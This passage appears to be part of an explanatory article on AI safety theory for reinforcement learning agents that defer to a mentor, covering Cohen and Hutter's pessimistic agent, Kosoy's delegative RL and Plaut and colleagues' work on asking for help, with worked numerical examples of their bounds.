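Suppose the mentor then uses the new setting and gets a good run. Models 1 and 2 now have a combined weight of 0.986, so model 3 drops out of the top set. The worst case for the new setting rises to 0.60, and the agent starts using that setting without help. The chance of a request falls to about 9 per cent. If nine of the next ten runs are good and one is poor, model 1's weight rises above 0.99 and it becomes the only model in the top set. Y is then 0.84, which X can't exceed, so the requests stop.

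With β at 0.85, the agent would have excluded model 3 from the start and tried the new setting on its own. If model 3 were true, that first attempt would have had a 90% chance of destroying the machine.

### Why beta can stay constant

β never changed in this example. The agent became less cautious because the models in its top set changed. Cohen and Hutter prove a general version of this result, which they call the merging of top opinions. If the true environment has a positive prior probability, then with probability one the predictions of all the top models converge to the true probabilities of what the agent will observe. Roughly, a model either comes to predict correctly or loses its weight. The worst case among the top models therefore approaches the truth, as a fixed percentile does when a posterior narrows.

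The models' predictions need to match only for the policies that the agent and mentor actually follow, and can still differ for actions that nobody takes. Suppose one model matches the truth except that pressing a red button ends all reward. As long as nobody presses the button, both models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the false model starts with a tenth of the true model's weight, the two end up at about 0.09 and 0.91 once the other models have faded. At β = 0.95 the agent has to include both, and it never presses the button. It stays cautious about the button however much other experience it gains, even as its caution about familiar actions fades. If the false model started with a hundredth of the true model's weight, the agent would eventually exclude it.

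### Three guarantees and their assumptions

Cohen and Hutter assume in all three of their main results that the agent's list of world-models includes the true environment and that its list of policies includes the mentor's policy. They also assume that rewards are bounded and that the true reward never falls below some positive level.

In the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's, with probability one. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time. However, the theorem compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects would still satisfy it if the mentor could do no better from there.

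The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, but this doesn't bound the total number of requests. For example, a probability of 1/ln t at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 79,000 requests in the first million steps.

**Precedent.** For a given event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

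where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c_E is the relative weight of a false model like the one with the red button, which matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While this model is in the top set, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or asks the mentor if every option is that bad. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, but the agent's list must include every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, and recognising E must be possible within similar limits.

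This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, which is a strong reason not to lower β as experience grows. It can also require an extreme β, such as 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent when w(μ) and c_E are both 0.001. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which can raise w(μ), the weight of the true model. If that weight rose close to 1, a β of 0.99999 would be enough. More experience can't raise c_E, because the two models predict the same observations until E happens.

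These results don't show how long the agent needs. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism required.

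### Delegation with a known rate

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains rates by considering a much smaller class of environments. Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and an advisor's policy. The advisor must never enter a trap (a state that permanently destroys value) and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε in every state.

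The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it over a fixed interval. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

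Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The regret against the optimal policy is at most of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Raising the horizon from 10,000 to 100 million steps multiplies the delegations by ten and divides the average loss per step by ten. But the bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With only ten hypotheses, and ignoring the constant, the regret bound is uninformative until H exceeds several million.

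The threshold η scales as H^(−1/4), where H is the horizon, so an agent with a longer horizon has to rule hypotheses out more carefully. The designer sets η for a given horizon before the run, and it then stays fixed. As with a constant β, the agent delegates less often over time because more actions pass the same test.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of states is unrealistic for a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x adds at most L times the distance between x and x′ to the chance of catastrophe.

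Even this isn't enough in general. They prove that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are enough of them for the probability of catastrophe to approach one.

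The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and updates the weights after asking the mentor at occasional random times. Before acting, it also compares the current situation with earlier ones where this distance check led it to ask and the mentor chose the action it now plans to take. If none is close enough, it asks again. The random requests limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake.

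In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state and runs separately, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to the mentor. If n numbers describe each situation, both regret and the number of requests for help over T steps grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. The share of steps with a request therefore falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again up to logarithms.

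| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues describe these rates as barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial offline dataset could improve them a lot. The distance at which the agent asks is T^(−1/(n+1)), so the test is again stricter for longer runs, because the same total risk is spread over more steps.

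| Work | Standard of comparison | Growth in requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor, from the agent's current situation | Probability goes to zero, no rate |
| Kosoy | Optimal policy | H^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Mentor's total reward from the same start | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

These exponents aren't directly comparable. Kosoy's is much smaller because the agent only has to choose among a few known hypotheses, while Plaut and colleagues' agent has to cover a continuous space with examples.

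### From theory to working agents

Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable unless its list of models is very simple. They argue that the design can inspire approximations, and that any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning will make it more practical. The code project *pessimistic agents* replaces the posterior over worlds with a distribution over action values and chooses actions using a low quantile of that distribution. Its developers report that a version for finitely many states shows the expected behaviour and safety results. They list the version for deep networks as work in progress and the faithful Bayesian version as on hold.

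Plaut and colleagues avoid the posterior, but their agent must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem. One step of their algorithm also takes a lot of computation, and they say it isn't ready for practical use. Some encouraging evidence comes from a simpler setting, the video game CoinRun, where agents often learn the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several rules for requesting help in the game and found that asking improved performance consistently.

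Approximation could also break the main assumption, that the true model is on the list. If it is missing, the top models may agree with each other and still be wrong, as in the earlier cases of misspecified posteriors.

### A mentor who errs, changes or isn't there

The precedent theorem covers only unprecedented events, so once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem gives no guarantee that the agent won't repeat it. Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive to a mistake by its advisor. If the advisor takes an action that the true hypothesis rules out, Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, and the agent may then treat the action as safe.

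Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the system. Cohen and Hutter argue for mentors who act over mentors who only watch and intervene, because a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster but is also unlikely to carry it out by accident.

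In experiments from *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), agents learned from an expert mentor who was right only some of the time. When the expert erred by choosing at random among the wrong actions, the data were at worst useless. The agents did worse than with no expert when the expert was adversarial and rarely right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which the agent learns which expert answers are worth requesting and how to correct them. Its guarantee assumes that the best correction for each expert is a fixed rule, so it may not hold for an expert whose mistakes change.

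Once the agent rarely makes requests, it has difficulty noticing a change in the mentor. At one request per thousand steps, it needs about 20,000 steps to see 20 examples of the new behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows the mentor's policy to change with the history, provided that this changing policy is on the agent's list. Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy.

The mentor may also be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only follow an existing policy or do nothing, and that learns nothing when it does nothing. The policy works in one known situation. Its reward can change only gradually with distance from that situation, but can become arbitrarily bad. The agent never follows the policy beyond a distance of ln T. Within that distance, it follows the policy until it learns from the data that doing so is harmful.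 Its average regret goes to zero if situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve this if every situation is extremely unfamiliar.

The permitted distance is 6.9 for a thousand steps and 13.8 for a million. A longer run justifies more risk in this model because it can make up for a larger single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is therefore catastrophic for every length of run, which makes the model a poor fit for fatal accidents.

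### Dangers that first appear late

If the agent asked the mentor with probability 1/t, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of asking when a new danger appeared at step one million. In the methods above, requests depend on the situation instead. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, a new danger can lower the worst-case value Y, which makes a request more likely, and the agent always asks if Y reaches zero. In Plaut and colleagues' method, an unfamiliar state triggers a request however late it occurs.

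Each safeguard depends on the agent recognising the danger. With β at 0.99, a world-model that correctly predicts disaster but has a posterior weight of only 0.001 may be outside the top set, and the agent may then act without asking the mentor. Its clean record would be weak evidence of safety, because n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, and those trials didn't include the new situation.

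Raising β brings more such models into the set but can also paralyse the agent. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen accepts that the agent can't act if every action has a plausible account of how it will end badly. Cohen replies that more training data, including data from a mentor, can rule out such accounts for courses of action that have turned out fine. That works for dangers that resemble ones the mentor has already dealt with, but the agent still needs an available mentor when an unprecedented danger arises.
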